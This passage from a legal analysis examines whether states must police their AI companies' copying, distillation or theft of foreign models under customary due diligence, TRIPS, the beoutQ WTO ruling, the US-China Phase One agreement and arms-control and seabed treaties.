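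In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Albania kept a close watch on the channel, and experts found that its lookouts would have noticed the minelaying.

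The Court held that a state's control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof, so Britain could not rely simply on the mines being in Albanian waters. But because the territorial state holds most of the evidence in such cases, the victim state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided it leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

The American agencies' assessment that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation would not meet that standard without supporting evidence. The agencies would also have to specify what the government knew. China knew that its companies used distillation, since its policy package of January 2026 recommended the technique. But a duty would arise only if officials knew of the specific fact that made a particular campaign unlawful or dangerous, such as a break-in or a plan to release a model that could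 attack hospitals.

It is also harder to infer that H knew what L was doing than it was to infer that Albania knew about the minelaying. Lookouts above a narrow channel could see ships laying mines, but a regulator in H cannot see from outside that L is buying access to M through intermediaries abroad, and encrypted requests to M look much like other internet traffic. S would have a stronger case if L trained the derivative on a state-run computing cluster whose operators had examined the data.

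A notice from S can remove much of this doubt. In the Tehran embassy case, the Court found that the Iranian authorities were fully aware of the urgent need to act, because the embassy had appealed to them for help. For cyber operations, a group of UN governmental experts concluded in 2021 that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful act or another state has notified it in good faith, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

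To be useful, a notice should name L, list the accounts and dates, and explain what is unlawful or dangerous about L's conduct. H does not have to accept all of this as true, but it can no longer claim that it had no reason to investigate. The notice is evidence of H's knowledge only from the date H receives it. If L finished the distillation in March and S complained in June, the complaint cannot show that H knew in March, though H may still have to act before L releases the model.

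By this standard, the Chengdu meeting and the September advisory gave China notice of some things but not others. China could argue that the advisory's mistaken dates made it a poor basis for an investigation, but small errors would not excuse ignoring it altogether. The complaint that Reuters described from Chengdu was about copying and possible intellectual-property theft, which is not a warning that a particular derivative endangers hospitals.

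H may also be responsible for not knowing what it should have known. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court held in paragraph 431 that a state's duty to prevent genocide arises when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The UN experts' 2021 report calls on states to take feasible steps to detect and investigate wrongful cyber activity, but not to monitor everything that happens on their networks. Okwori (2026) argues in *The Obligation Within the Obligation* that monitoring networks is the most important step in preventing cyber harm, but acknowledges that this raises privacy concerns. H could learn about L's model much less intrusively by asking L what it trained the model on and testing the model before release.

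### What H had the capacity to do

The Court refused to attribute the Srebrenica massacres to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent them. In paragraph 430, it asked whether a state had the "capacity to influence effectively" the people likely to commit genocide, or already committing it. This capacity depends on the state's distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links with those people. Belgrade had strong links with the Bosnian Serb leaders and did nothing to restrain them.

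S can meet this test much more easily than the effective control test, because it would have to show that H could have put serious pressure on L, not that H's officials ran L's training. The lower threshold is fair because H is responsible only for what it did with its own influence.

The Court warned in the same judgment that it was not setting a general rule for every duty to prevent, but it has used paragraph 430 in other contexts. In paragraph 247 of the climate opinion, it cited that paragraph to support the point that due diligence depends on a state's circumstances and its capacity to influence events.

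H usually has plenty of influence over L, because L's offices, managers and bank accounts are in H, where regulators can demand documents, impose fines or suspend a license. If L trains in a rented data center abroad, H cannot send inspectors there without the other state's consent, but it can still give orders to L's managers at home. Such legal limits are part of the test, since the Court held that a state may act only as far as international law permits.

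H's capacity to stop the harm falls sharply once L publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. If S warns H before the release and H waits until afterwards to act, H should not be able to excuse itself by saying that nothing more can be done.

H has to try to stop the harm, and proving that L would have disobeyed would not be a defense either. In paragraph 430, the Court considered it irrelevant whether the means available to the state would have been enough, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded where one would have failed.

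How much a state must do also depends on its wealth and institutions. The climate opinion repeats the Commission's view that, under international law, more care is expected of a state with a well-developed economy and advanced systems of governance. A small state that has never regulated software might satisfy the duty by asking S for technical help and ordering L to delay the release. A state with a large AI industry, its own testing laboratories and a licensing system for models would have to do considerably more.

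### What counts as reasonable measures

States must enforce their laws as well as pass them. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had allowed a pulp mill on the river that forms their border. The International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had to adopt appropriate rules, enforce them vigilantly and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them (para. 197). The Court was interpreting a treaty about the river, but the climate opinion cites the same paragraph as a general standard for judging how states regulate private actors.

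Argentina won only part of its case. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform the river commission about the project and to notify Argentina, but it found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence in preventing pollution. S would face a similar burden of proof. It could not win simply by showing that L had copied M, or by proposing stricter rules than H had adopted.

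Suppose S warns H that L is about to release the dangerous derivative, and encloses test results. H's regulator could demand the training records, run its own tests and order L to hold back the weights until the tests are finished. If the tests show no unusual danger, H may allow the release and explain its reasons to S. That would probably satisfy H's duty of diligence even if a criminal later misused the model. But if the regulator forwards the letter to L, accepts a one-line denial and closes the file, H will have trouble showing any diligence.

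H has to do more when the danger is greater. In the climate opinion, the Court tied the standard of care to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, and it expected states to use readily available technology. It also held that a state breaches due diligence if it ignores plausible indications of a potential risk. By analogy, if a reliable test for dangerous hacking skills takes two days, H could not easily justify skipping it. The Court has also required environmental impact assessments for projects that may cause significant harm across a border. A safety evaluation before release serves a similar purpose, but no customary rule yet requires one for AI models.

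Voluntary pledges would probably not suffice on their own. Suppose H's AI companies promise not to open accounts under false names and to test their models before release, but H gives no agency the power to check. The Court held in paragraph 282 of the text published by the United Nations that appropriate measures must regulate public and private operators and come with effective enforcement and monitoring. A promise that L can break without consequences does not meet that standard. However, the Court was writing about climate change, and a lesser risk might justify lighter measures. H could also point to paragraph 287, which allows non-binding standards to inform what due diligence requires.

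A pledge is more persuasive if H supervises it, for example through a regulator that audits the companies each year and can stop a release when one of them cheats. H could then defend its decision to start with voluntary rules. That defense would weaken if S showed that L had broken the pledge and H had kept relying on it.

Even if S wins, it may not receive compensation. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide but ordered no compensation for that failure, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried. S might likewise prove that H did nothing, but not that an order from H would have stopped the copying or the later attack on a hospital. S might then get only a declaration that H had broken the law, which could still be useful, particularly if L had not yet released the model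 and H remained under a duty to act.

### The argument that states must already regulate dangerous AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have an international duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. If that is right, S would not need to establish a duty by analogy with the smelter and pulp mill cases, at least for the most dangerous derivatives.

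Druzin and colleagues argue that states must regulate now to reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but many experts think the risk is more than trivial, and the harm would be irreversible. Under the precautionary principle, which Druzin and colleagues treat as a general principle of international law, incomplete scientific proof is not a reason for states to delay preventive measures in such a situation. They combine this principle with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

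The climate opinion gives them some support. The Court agreed with the law of the sea tribunal that a state cannot ignore plausible signs of danger, even where the science is unsettled. But it used precaution to decide how much care a state must take under an existing duty to protect the environment. On that approach, precaution can make an existing duty stricter but cannot create a duty to regulate AI. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal scope of the precautionary principle is still disputed.

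S would also have to explain why H's human rights duties protect people in S. Human rights treaties generally oblige a state to protect people within its own jurisdiction, and a patient in a hospital in S is normally outside H's. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee took a broader view, saying that states should regulate companies based in their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad. The Committee's comments are influential but not binding, and H could argue that a criminal's later use of L's model is not a direct impact. In a dispute with China, the United States would have to rely instead on a customary right to life, because China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty that the Committee interprets.

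State practice can support arguments for or against a duty to regulate extinction risk from AI. Druzin and colleagues note that existing AI laws cover matters such as privacy, discrimination and consumer safety, and they see the lack of rules on extinction as a gap that states must fill. A skeptic could answer that more states would have regulated this risk by now if they believed they had a duty to do so.

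The argument has little bearing on most derivatives. A smaller model that writes factory software more cheaply does not threaten human survival, however L obtained the training data. If a model might threaten human survival, the duty would apply to S as well as H, and the first company that needed regulating would probably be S's own developer, which has the original model.

### Whether a general duty exists

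H's most basic defense is that customary law contains no general duty of due diligence for what companies do with computers. Governments at the United Nations have been arguing for more than a decade over whether this duty exists.

In 2015, the UN group of governmental experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with information and communications technology. UNIDIR reports that some states nevertheless regard due diligence as a binding rule in cyberspace, and that states disagree about its legal status, how much a state must know and how serious the harm must be for the rule to apply.

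The Netherlands said in 2019 that it considers due diligence an obligation in its own right, and Japan said in 2021 that international law imposes such an obligation for cyber operations. Okwori lists Israel, Canada and the United Kingdom among the states that treat the duty as voluntary. The line between these groups is not always clear. Digital Watch, a site that follows internet policy, reports that Canada joined the European Union and Switzerland in expressing disappointment at how a draft UN text had handled due diligence and other legal subjects, though a government can want more discussion of a duty without accepting that it is already bound by it.

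The talks have since moved to a new UN forum, the Global Mechanism. It held its first substantive session in July 2026, with separate time for voluntary norms and international law, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

Even if the 2015 norm were binding, S could have trouble using it against distillation. The norm is about internationally wrongful acts, and breaking a developer's terms of use or S's export law is not one. S could invoke the norm more plausibly if L hacked into S's servers.

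The International Law Commission may eventually clarify the law. It added due diligence to its program of work in May 2025 and appointed Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who drafts reports for the others to debate. *Due diligence in international law*, an official Commission guide to the project, still lists it as work in progress.

Ridings told the European legal advisers that due diligence has two main forms. Some states treat it as a duty in itself, along the lines of *Corfu Channel*. More often, lawyers treat it as a standard for judging whether a state has complied with another rule, such as the duty to prevent environmental harm. The difference could decide a case about L. If due diligence is a duty in itself, S can rely on it directly, provided S identifies a right that L's conduct threatens. If it is only a standard, S must first find another rule that requires H to protect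 S from what L is doing.

Her first report, dated March 4, 2026, traces the concept from the nineteenth century and sets out the issues for later work. It takes no final position on whether due diligence is a primary obligation or belongs to the rules on responsibility. When the Commission debated the report in July, Commission member Mario Oyarzábal agreed that it was too early to decide (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, 2026). He proposed treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation, the duty to prevent significant harm as its environmental version, and due diligence as the standard for judging compliance with that duty.

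S could use that proposal, because a broad no-harm rule need not be limited to pollution. Oyarzábal noted that several states had argued in the climate proceedings for a duty that extends beyond environmental harm and has a lower threshold. But he warned the Commission against treating environmental law as a template for all other fields. The International Law Association, a scholarly body, had disbanded its study group on due diligence because it could not find a workable method for comparing fields. H would quote Oyarzábal's warning whenever S cited cases about a smelter or a pulp mill to support a claim about AI.

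The role of private companies is also unsettled. Oyarzábal observed that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate businesses that cause harm abroad, and asked for later reports to examine how those duties fit with the general law of responsibility. He also called for more study of when a state "ought to have known" of a risk, and suggested that better technology raises the standard. A state that already inspects AI models for its own purposes could then find it harder to claim it had missed the danger in L's.

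## Trade and intellectual property treaties that oblige states to police copying

Customary law probably does not require home state H to protect the revenue of model M's developer, but states can take on such a duty by treaty, and most already have. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) binds every member of the World Trade Organization, including the United States and China. Each member must give foreign right holders ways to enforce their copyrights, patents, trade secrets and similar rights in its territory. If H fails to do this, source state S can complain about H's own courts and prosecutors without having to prove that company L acted for H.

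### The duties in TRIPS

Article 39 protects "undisclosed information", which mostly means trade secrets. A member must let people and companies prevent others from acquiring, using or disclosing it without their consent in a way contrary to honest commercial practices. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A footnote lists breach of contract and breach of confidence among the dishonest practices. It also covers third parties who acquire the information when they know, or are grossly negligent in not knowing, that someone used such practices to get it.

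Article 41.1 of TRIPS requires members to have procedures that permit effective action against any infringement of the rights in the agreement, with remedies that deter further infringement. Under Article 42, right holders must have access to civil courts and may use independent lawyers. Both articles apply to trade secrets, because TRIPS counts undisclosed information as intellectual property.

Article 61, which covers criminal law, is much narrower. Members must provide for criminal procedures and penalties to be applied at least to willful trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale. They may also criminalize other infringements, such as the theft of trade secrets, but TRIPS does not oblige them to.

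Article 73 is a security exception. Among other things, it allows a member to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

### The beoutQ case

The closest decided case is about sports broadcasts. On June 5, 2017, Saudi Arabia cut relations with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. It also blocked the website of beIN, a Qatari company with exclusive rights to show major sports events in the region. That August, a new broadcaster called beoutQ began retransmitting ten of beIN's channels with its own logo over beIN's. It started online and then moved to satellite, using set-top boxes that Saudi shops reportedly sold for about $100. It also sold advertising. By beIN's count, beoutQ pirated 33,488 sports events between March 2018 and October 2019, sometimes seconds behind the original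 broadcast.

Qatar took the matter to the WTO in October 2018, and the panel issued its report, *Saudi Arabia* (WTO, 2020), on June 16, 2020. Saudi Arabia refused to deal with Qatar in the proceedings but answered the panel's questions. It denied any relationship with beoutQ and said beoutQ had no location in the country. It also said that Arabsat, the satellite operator, had established that Arabsat's frequencies did not carry beoutQ's broadcasts. It argued that foreign right holders had sent only unsupported allegations, and that the authorities could not prosecute anyone without credible evidence and the right holders' cooperation.

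The panel never identified beoutQ's owners. It found that prominent Saudis had promoted the service, that beoutQ targeted the Saudi market, that Arabsat's satellites carried its broadcasts and that a Saudi distributor had helped deliver them. Together, these findings established a prima facie case (one that stands unless the other side rebuts it) that the people or companies operating beoutQ were subject to Saudi criminal jurisdiction. The right holders had repeatedly sent the Saudi authorities detailed information, but the authorities had not applied any criminal procedures. Saudi Arabia had reportedly seized thousands of set-top boxes, but it told the panel that it seized both beoutQ's and beIN's boxes because they were unlicensed. The panel held that such seizures did not satisfy Article 61.

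The breach of Article 61 was the Saudi authorities' own inaction, so the panel's reasoning did not depend on beoutQ being an organ of the state or acting under its control. The panel cited Articles 4 and 8 of the ILC Articles only when it set out the rules of attribution. Some municipalities went beyond inaction and promoted public screenings of beoutQ's 2018 World Cup broadcasts. Saudi Arabia answered that its government did not authorize such screenings. The panel pointed out that a state is responsible for every level of its government, and it took the screenings into account when it found the breach.

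Saudi law already made commercial piracy a crime, so the result depended on the words "to be applied" in Article 61. China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates argued as third parties that a member complies by writing the penalties into its law. The WTO panel held that this is not always enough and that members must put the penalties into practice. It accepted that a state need not prosecute every suspected pirate. If a state has taken no action, a panel must consider the evidence the state's authorities had and the other circumstances. According to Sanklecha's *A Look at the WTO Panel Report*, the ruling was the first to find a state in breach of Article 61.

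The panel also found that Saudi Arabia had, directly or indirectly, prevented beIN from hiring a Saudi lawyer to sue the pirate. This prevention breached the guarantee of independent counsel in Article 42 and, as a consequence, Article 41.1. Saudi news outlets had reported that people who expressed sympathy for Qatar could go to prison for five years, and there was evidence that law firms had refused the work. Qatar's complaint about the ban on Qatari travelers failed because the panel considered it speculative whether the ban would have kept beIN out of court if beIN had found a lawyer.

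### A split result on security

Saudi Arabia's main defense was the security exception. The panel applied the test from an earlier case about Russian restrictions on goods in transit. Under that test, a panel decides for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations. It then asks whether the state has identified its essential security interests and whether its measures are at least plausibly connected with protecting them.

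The panel accepted that the break with Qatar was an emergency. Saudi Arabia's policy was to end all contact with Qataris, and keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari client could plausibly be part of that policy. The exception therefore excused the breaches of Articles 41.1 and 42, but not the breach of Article 61, because Saudi prosecutors could have pursued beoutQ without dealing with any Qatari. The piracy also harmed other right holders, including European football leagues, from countries outside the dispute.

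Suppose H refuses to prosecute L for a copyright offense because H's army relies on L's model. The link between that refusal and H's security is more plausible than the one Saudi Arabia claimed, since the prosecution could put a military supplier out of business. But if H relied on the same part of Article 73 as Saudi Arabia, it would still have to show an emergency, and commercial rivalry over AI would probably not qualify. In 2022, the United States cited the situation in Hong Kong to defend a labeling rule, and another WTO panel held that the situation was not serious enough to count as an emergency.

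If the United States brought such a case against China, China could quote the United States' own argument from the beoutQ case in its defense. As a third party in that case, the United States argued that each state decides for itself whether the security exception applies.

### What became of the report

Both governments claimed to have won. Qatar's Government Communications Office, in *Saudi Arabia found in breach of World Trade Organization obligations*, welcomed a ruling against Saudi Arabia for refusing to act against a "Saudi-based" pirate. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia committed to fighting copyright piracy* reported that the panel had fully accepted the security defense and had not found that any pirate was based in the Kingdom. The first Saudi claim is wrong, because the panel rejected the defense on Article 61. The second is defensible as worded but omits the finding that beoutQ's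 operators were, prima facie, within Saudi criminal jurisdiction. Cabrera Blázquez (2020), in *WTO*, calls beoutQ a Saudi Arabian broadcaster, which goes further than the panel did.

Saudi Arabia appealed the panel report on July 28, 2020. WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body could not hear this one because members had not agreed on how to fill its vacancies, as antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020) explains. Qatar called for arbitration instead, and its Government Communications Office asserted in *Saudi Arabia seeks to appeal its loss before the WTO* that a WTO member may take countermeasures when another party prevents effective dispute settlement.

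The case ended after Gulf leaders signed a reconciliation agreement at AlUla in January 2021. A year later, according to Egypt Independent, WTO notices showed that Saudi Arabia had withdrawn its appeal and Qatar had suspended its request for adoption of the panel report. In April 2022, Qatar notified the WTO that it had agreed to terminate the dispute and would not seek adoption of the panel report, as the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* records.

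The report therefore never became binding, even on Saudi Arabia. The Appellate Body held in 1996 that a panel may still find useful guidance in the reasoning of an unadopted report, so S can cite the beoutQ report. H can ask a new panel to disagree with it, and China has already argued for the narrower reading of Article 61. As long as the Appellate Body has no members, H could also appeal a defeat and leave the dispute unresolved, as Saudi Arabia did.

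### Stolen weights as a trade secret

The weights of a closed-weight model fit Article 39 well. Competitors do not have them, they are valuable largely for that reason, and developers normally restrict access to them. H could dispute the last point if the developer had left the file on an open server. But if the developer took ordinary precautions, H must give the developer a way to stop L from acquiring or using the weights by dishonest means. Fine-tuning is a use, so the duty covers what L does in H even if the theft took place in S. If L bought the file from a criminal, the footnote on third parties applies, since an AI company offered a rival's closed weights would almost certainly suspect that they were stolen.

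However, M's weights may stop being secret, and so lose this protection, if the thief posts them online and thousands of people download them. The developer could still have a claim against the thief, but it would be hard to argue that Article 39 requires H to stop a company that first finds the file a year later. The openly released weights of GPT-oss-20b were never secret in this sense.

H has probably done what Articles 39, 41 and 42 require if its law lets the developer sue L and its courts can order L to stop and to pay damages, even if a court rejects the claim after a fair trial. S needs to show a gap in H's law or a real obstacle to using it. This will be difficult if the developer has never tried to sue. beIN had not sued beoutQ either, but it had evidence that Saudi law firms would not represent it.

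### Weights, copyright and criminal penalties

Because Article 61 does not oblige states to punish the theft of trade secrets, S can use the panel's main finding only if L's copying is also copyright piracy. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled. TRIPS protects computer programs and some compilations of data, but not mathematical concepts or methods of operation. The developer could argue that the weights are part of the program that produces M's answers, or a compilation shaped by its engineers' choices about data and training. L would reply that the weights are not instructions written by a programmer, and that an automatic process, rather than a person, selected the billions of numbers. This reply is strong in countries that require a human author, though a court could still take the engineers' choices into account.

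S would have an easier case if L had also stolen the software that runs M. Copyright clearly protects code that programmers wrote, and if L copied it willfully for a commercial service, Article 61 could apply even if copyright did not cover the weights.

The piracy would also have to be on a commercial scale. The leading authority is a 2009 panel report in a case the United States brought against China. As the beoutQ panel recounts, the test is the usual magnitude of commercial activity for the product in its market, which may be small or large. L can serve thousands of customers from a few copies of M, whereas a DVD pirate would have to make thousands of copies to do the same. A panel could reasonably treat L's service as commercial scale, although none has considered the question for AI models.

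Article 61's rule on counterfeit trademarks is unlikely to help. It could apply if L sold its derivative under M's brand name, but companies that copy a rival's model usually want to promote their own brand.

### Answers sold to customers

Distillation is much harder to bring within Article 39, because M's developer sends the model's answers to L and to anyone else who pays. An answer that any customer can obtain is not secret in the ordinary sense. L's breach of contract is a dishonest practice under the footnote to Article 39, but that makes no difference, because the article protects only undisclosed information.

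The developer's better argument is that the answers are secret as a whole. Under Article 39, information can be secret "as a body" even if its components are not. A single answer reveals little about M, but millions of well-chosen answers can transfer some of its abilities to another model. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court similarly held that using a bot to collect a very large number of insurance quotes from a company's website could amount to misappropriating its database, even though anyone could get individual quotes there.

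L could answer that the bot copied part of a database Compulife already had. M's developer has no archive of the answers L collected, because M generated them when L asked. L has learned what the product can do by using it, which resembles reverse engineering, and many legal systems allow companies to take apart a product they have bought. The developer would reply that its terms forbade this. A national court could find for either side, but Article 39 doesn't clearly require H to treat mass collection of answers as theft of a secret.

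A model's internal instructions and full reasoning, which developers may hide from customers, are better candidates for trade secret protection than its answers. If L uses a jailbreak to extract them, it obtains information the developer meant to keep secret. H could object that a secret that a few clever questions can reveal was not well protected, so S would want evidence of the developer's precautions.

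Copyright offers even less protection against distillation. L's student model has its own weights, so L has not copied M's, and a copyright claim would have to rest on the text of the answers. A US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, and a model's answer to a technical question may not have one. Even where an answer is protected, the developer may not own the rights, because the major American developers have commonly assigned any rights they hold in outputs to their customers. S therefore has little basis for arguing that Article 61 requires H to prosecute L for distillation.

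### The Phase One agreement

The *Economic and Trade Agreement* (2020) between the United States and China, usually called Phase One, fills part of the gap that TRIPS leaves in criminal law. It was part of an attempt to settle the two countries' trade war. Unlike the pledge on commercial hacking that Obama and Xi made in 2015, it is binding. Its first chapter contains detailed duties on trade secrets.

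| Subject | Duty of both states | Further duty of China |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Make it possible to hold any person or company liable | Define the "operators" who can be liable to include all people, groups and companies |
| Which acts count | Cover all methods of trade-secret theft | List electronic intrusion, breach of a duty of secrecy, and unauthorized use of a secret received under a duty to protect it or limit its use |
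| Proof in civil cases | Shift the burden to the accused once the holder has reasonable initial evidence, which may be circumstantial | Shift it, for example, where the accused had access to the secret and used materially the same information |
| Urgent court orders | Provide prompt and effective measures against the use of stolen secrets | Treat use or attempted use as urgent enough to allow a preliminary injunction |
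| Criminal law | Apply criminal procedures and penalties to willful misappropriation, without requiring proof of actual loss before an investigation | Cover at least theft, fraud, intrusion for an unlawful purpose, and unauthorized or improper use of a computer system |
| Level of penalties | Provide civil remedies and criminal penalties that deter future theft | Punish at or near the existing maximum at first, then raise the ranges for damages, fines and prison terms |

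China had to make most of the changes, because the United States affirmed that its own law was already adequate. The US Trade Representative's *Phase One Agreement IP Fact Sheet* explains that the wider definition of who is liable would let companies sue former employees and hackers as well as rival manufacturers. But Covington's *U.S.-China "Phase One" Trade Deal* (2020) notes that recent Chinese legislation had already largely made the required changes.

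The agreement probably still binds both countries, but the evidence is limited. In October 2025, the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into whether China had carried out its commitments under the agreement, which makes sense only if the United States considered them to be in force. USTR's *Economic And Trade Agreement* page also still links to the text and to information about the office that handles disputes under it, though this proves little by itself because a web page can outlast the policy it describes. Either party can terminate the agreement by written notice, but neither appears to have done so. New tariffs and missed purchase targets may be breaches or grounds for complaint, but they do not automatically end a treaty.

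Enforcement is weak in any case, because the agreement has no independent tribunal. A complaint goes from officials to ministers, and if they cannot settle it, the complaining state may suspend an obligation or take another proportionate measure. If the other state thinks the complaining state has acted in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the agreement. The United States could therefore act on its own reading of the trade-secret chapter but could not get a judge to confirm it.

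### L's theft under Phase One

Suppose L is a Chinese company that breaks into an American developer's servers and fine-tunes the stolen weights. Electronic intrusion is the first act on China's list, so China must make L liable to the developer and, if L acted willfully, subject to criminal penalties.

The rule on proof could be especially useful to the developer, which will rarely have access to L's computers. A fine-tuned model's weights often still recognizably resemble its parent's. If the developer could show that L had an opportunity to obtain the weights and that the two files were materially the same, L would have to prove that it had not misappropriated them. But unless L has published its file, the developer may first need a court order to inspect it.

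The agreement requires China to apply the right laws as well as have them. Article 1.8 requires the "application" of criminal procedures and penalties, which is close to "to be applied" in TRIPS. The United States could argue that the beoutQ panel's reasoning also applies to this agreement, so China would be in breach if it did nothing despite strong evidence. It could also rely on Article 1.26, which requires Chinese administrative authorities to transfer a case for criminal enforcement if specific facts give rise to a reasonable suspicion of an intellectual-property crime. China would answer that Article 1.34 leaves the method of implementation to each party. That argument supports letting Chinese prosecutors choose between charges, but it is a weak justification for ignoring a well-documented theft.

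Article 1.23 could also matter if a Chinese ministry installed L's model. It requires the governments of the United States and China to ensure that their agencies, and the entities they own or control, use only licensed software. The United States could argue that L had no right to license a product made from stolen weights. China would reply that the ministry had a license from L and that the rule is aimed at ordinary pirated software. The American argument is untested, but its advantage is that the ministry's conduct is clearly attributable to China.

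### L's distillation under Phase One

Article 1.8 covers fraud and improper use of a computer system only when someone uses them to misappropriate a trade secret. In the alleged distillation campaigns, opening thousands of accounts under false names looks like fraud, and a court might call the automated collection of answers an improper use of a computer system. The developer would still have to show that M's answers, or something L extracted through them, was secret.

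The rule on limited use has the same problem. A developer could argue that it gave L access on condition that L would not train a competing model, and that L broke a duty to limit its use by training one. But Article 1.4 applies to a trade secret received under such a duty, not to every product sold with conditions.

The United States has a better argument under the chapter's opening commitment, which also protects "confidential business information". A footnote defines the term to include information of commercial value whose disclosure would likely cause substantial competitive harm. Regulating for Globalization's *A brief look at the IP chapter* (2020) calls the definition very broad. M's answers have commercial value, and a cheaper rival trained on them could do the developer substantial harm.

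This argument is still weak. The harm comes from training on the answers, not from disclosing them, and answers that the developer sells to any subscriber are hard to describe as confidential. Even if they counted as confidential business information, China would owe only the general duty to protect them effectively, because the detailed duties on liability, proof and criminal penalties refer only to trade secrets.

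The agreement does not forbid a government from encouraging distillation either. Its technology chapter bars each state from supporting or directing certain investments abroad meant to acquire foreign technology. Buying a subscription to a model is not such an investment, so China's January 2026 policy package would not break this rule.

AsiaOne reported from the July 2026 talks in Chengdu that China was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, which fits this distinction between theft and distillation. *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs* (Xu, 2026) reports that Beijing publicly rejected the allegations that month that Chinese companies had trained their models on American systems. The two positions are compatible, since a government can deny an accusation and still promise to act on better evidence.

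The Chengdu statement adds little to China's legal obligations, because TRIPS and Phase One already require it to act against trade-secret theft. The statement is not an admission that distillation is theft, but it could make it harder for China to claim later that stolen weights were purely a matter between companies. Saudi Arabia also told the WTO panel that it would act on credible evidence, and the panel then examined what evidence its authorities had received. The United States could similarly test China's offer by sending Chinese prosecutors a file on one company and one incident. Evidence of a break-in, or of hidden instructions extracted from a model, would put more legal pressure on China than a count of fraudulent accounts.

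## Treaty clauses that make states answer for their own developers

Governments wrote TRIPS and the Phase One agreement before anyone was distilling language models on an industrial scale. Neither treaty clearly protects a model's answers, but a treaty written for AI could. Suppose home state H and source state S have joined one that lists model M as controlled and forbids the parties to fine-tune or distill it without S's consent. The treaty would still need a clause on what H owes S when a private company like L does the copying. Existing treaties on weapons, seabed mining, space and terrorism offer five ways to write that clause.

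### Prohibit and prevent

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) requires each party to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of biological weapons on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. A state can prohibit these acts by passing a law, but whether it prevents them also depends on what other people do. If a court read the duty to prevent as an obligation of conduct, as the International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide, H could meet it even if L copied M anyway.

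No international court has interpreted Article IV, but one episode suggests that governments do not treat it as a guarantee. In 1993, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Japan had belonged to the convention since 1982 and had made biological weapons a crime. It failed to prevent the sect's program, yet no government appears to have accused it of a breach. This is weak evidence, since the details emerged years later and governments have many reasons not to complain about an ally.

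S could argue that if L fine-tuned M, H must have failed to take some "necessary" measure. H would reply that necessity depends on what it could have known beforehand. H has the better argument, because drafters who wanted a guarantee could have left out the words about measures.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) is more detailed. Each party must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids the party itself to do, and must back the ban with criminal penalties. It must also extend those penalties to its nationals anywhere in the world. If an AI treaty copied this article and L sent engineers to fine-tune M in a data center abroad, H would need a law under which it could prosecute those who were its nationals. But the duty to punish conduct abroad covers only nationals who are natural persons, so H would not have to punish L itself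 or engineers of other nationalities for conduct entirely abroad.

Article I of the same convention forbids the parties to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what it prohibits. That wording in an AI treaty would let S complain about the encouragement itself, much as the European Community complained about the Japanese ministry's requests to chipmakers. China's January 2026 package would still be hard to challenge, because Beijing could say it never meant the package to apply to controlled models.

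### Responsibility to ensure

Article 139 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) covers mining of the deep seabed beyond national waters. Companies may mine there only if a state sponsors them, and the sponsoring state has "the responsibility to ensure" that they follow the convention's rules. The leading interpretation is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The request for the opinion came after Nauru, a small Pacific state that wanted to sponsor a mining company, warned that it could not afford to pay for a serious accident.

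The Chamber held that the duty to ensure is an obligation of conduct, under which a sponsoring state must use adequate means and do its utmost. It supported this reading with the French and Spanish texts, which use *veiller à* and *velar*, verbs that suggest watching over something. It added that drafters choose "ensure" when they think it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every private violation but unsatisfactory to let the state rely on the rule that private conduct is not its own.

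The state must pass laws and take administrative measures, which may include active supervision of the company, and must keep them under review. A contract with the company is not enough, because other states could not enforce it and might never see it. If H's only control over L were a confidential agreement in which L promised not to touch M, H would be in breach from the start, even if L kept its promise.

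As in the climate opinion, the required care increases with the risk, and this affects how often a state must inspect. A company can fine-tune a model in a few days, whereas it could not build and dismantle a seabed mine between two yearly inspections. S would argue that yearly inspections do not meet the convention's "reasonably appropriate" standard for work so quick and easy to hide. H could defend them if it also required L to keep tamper-resistant records of its chip use and checked those records at each visit.

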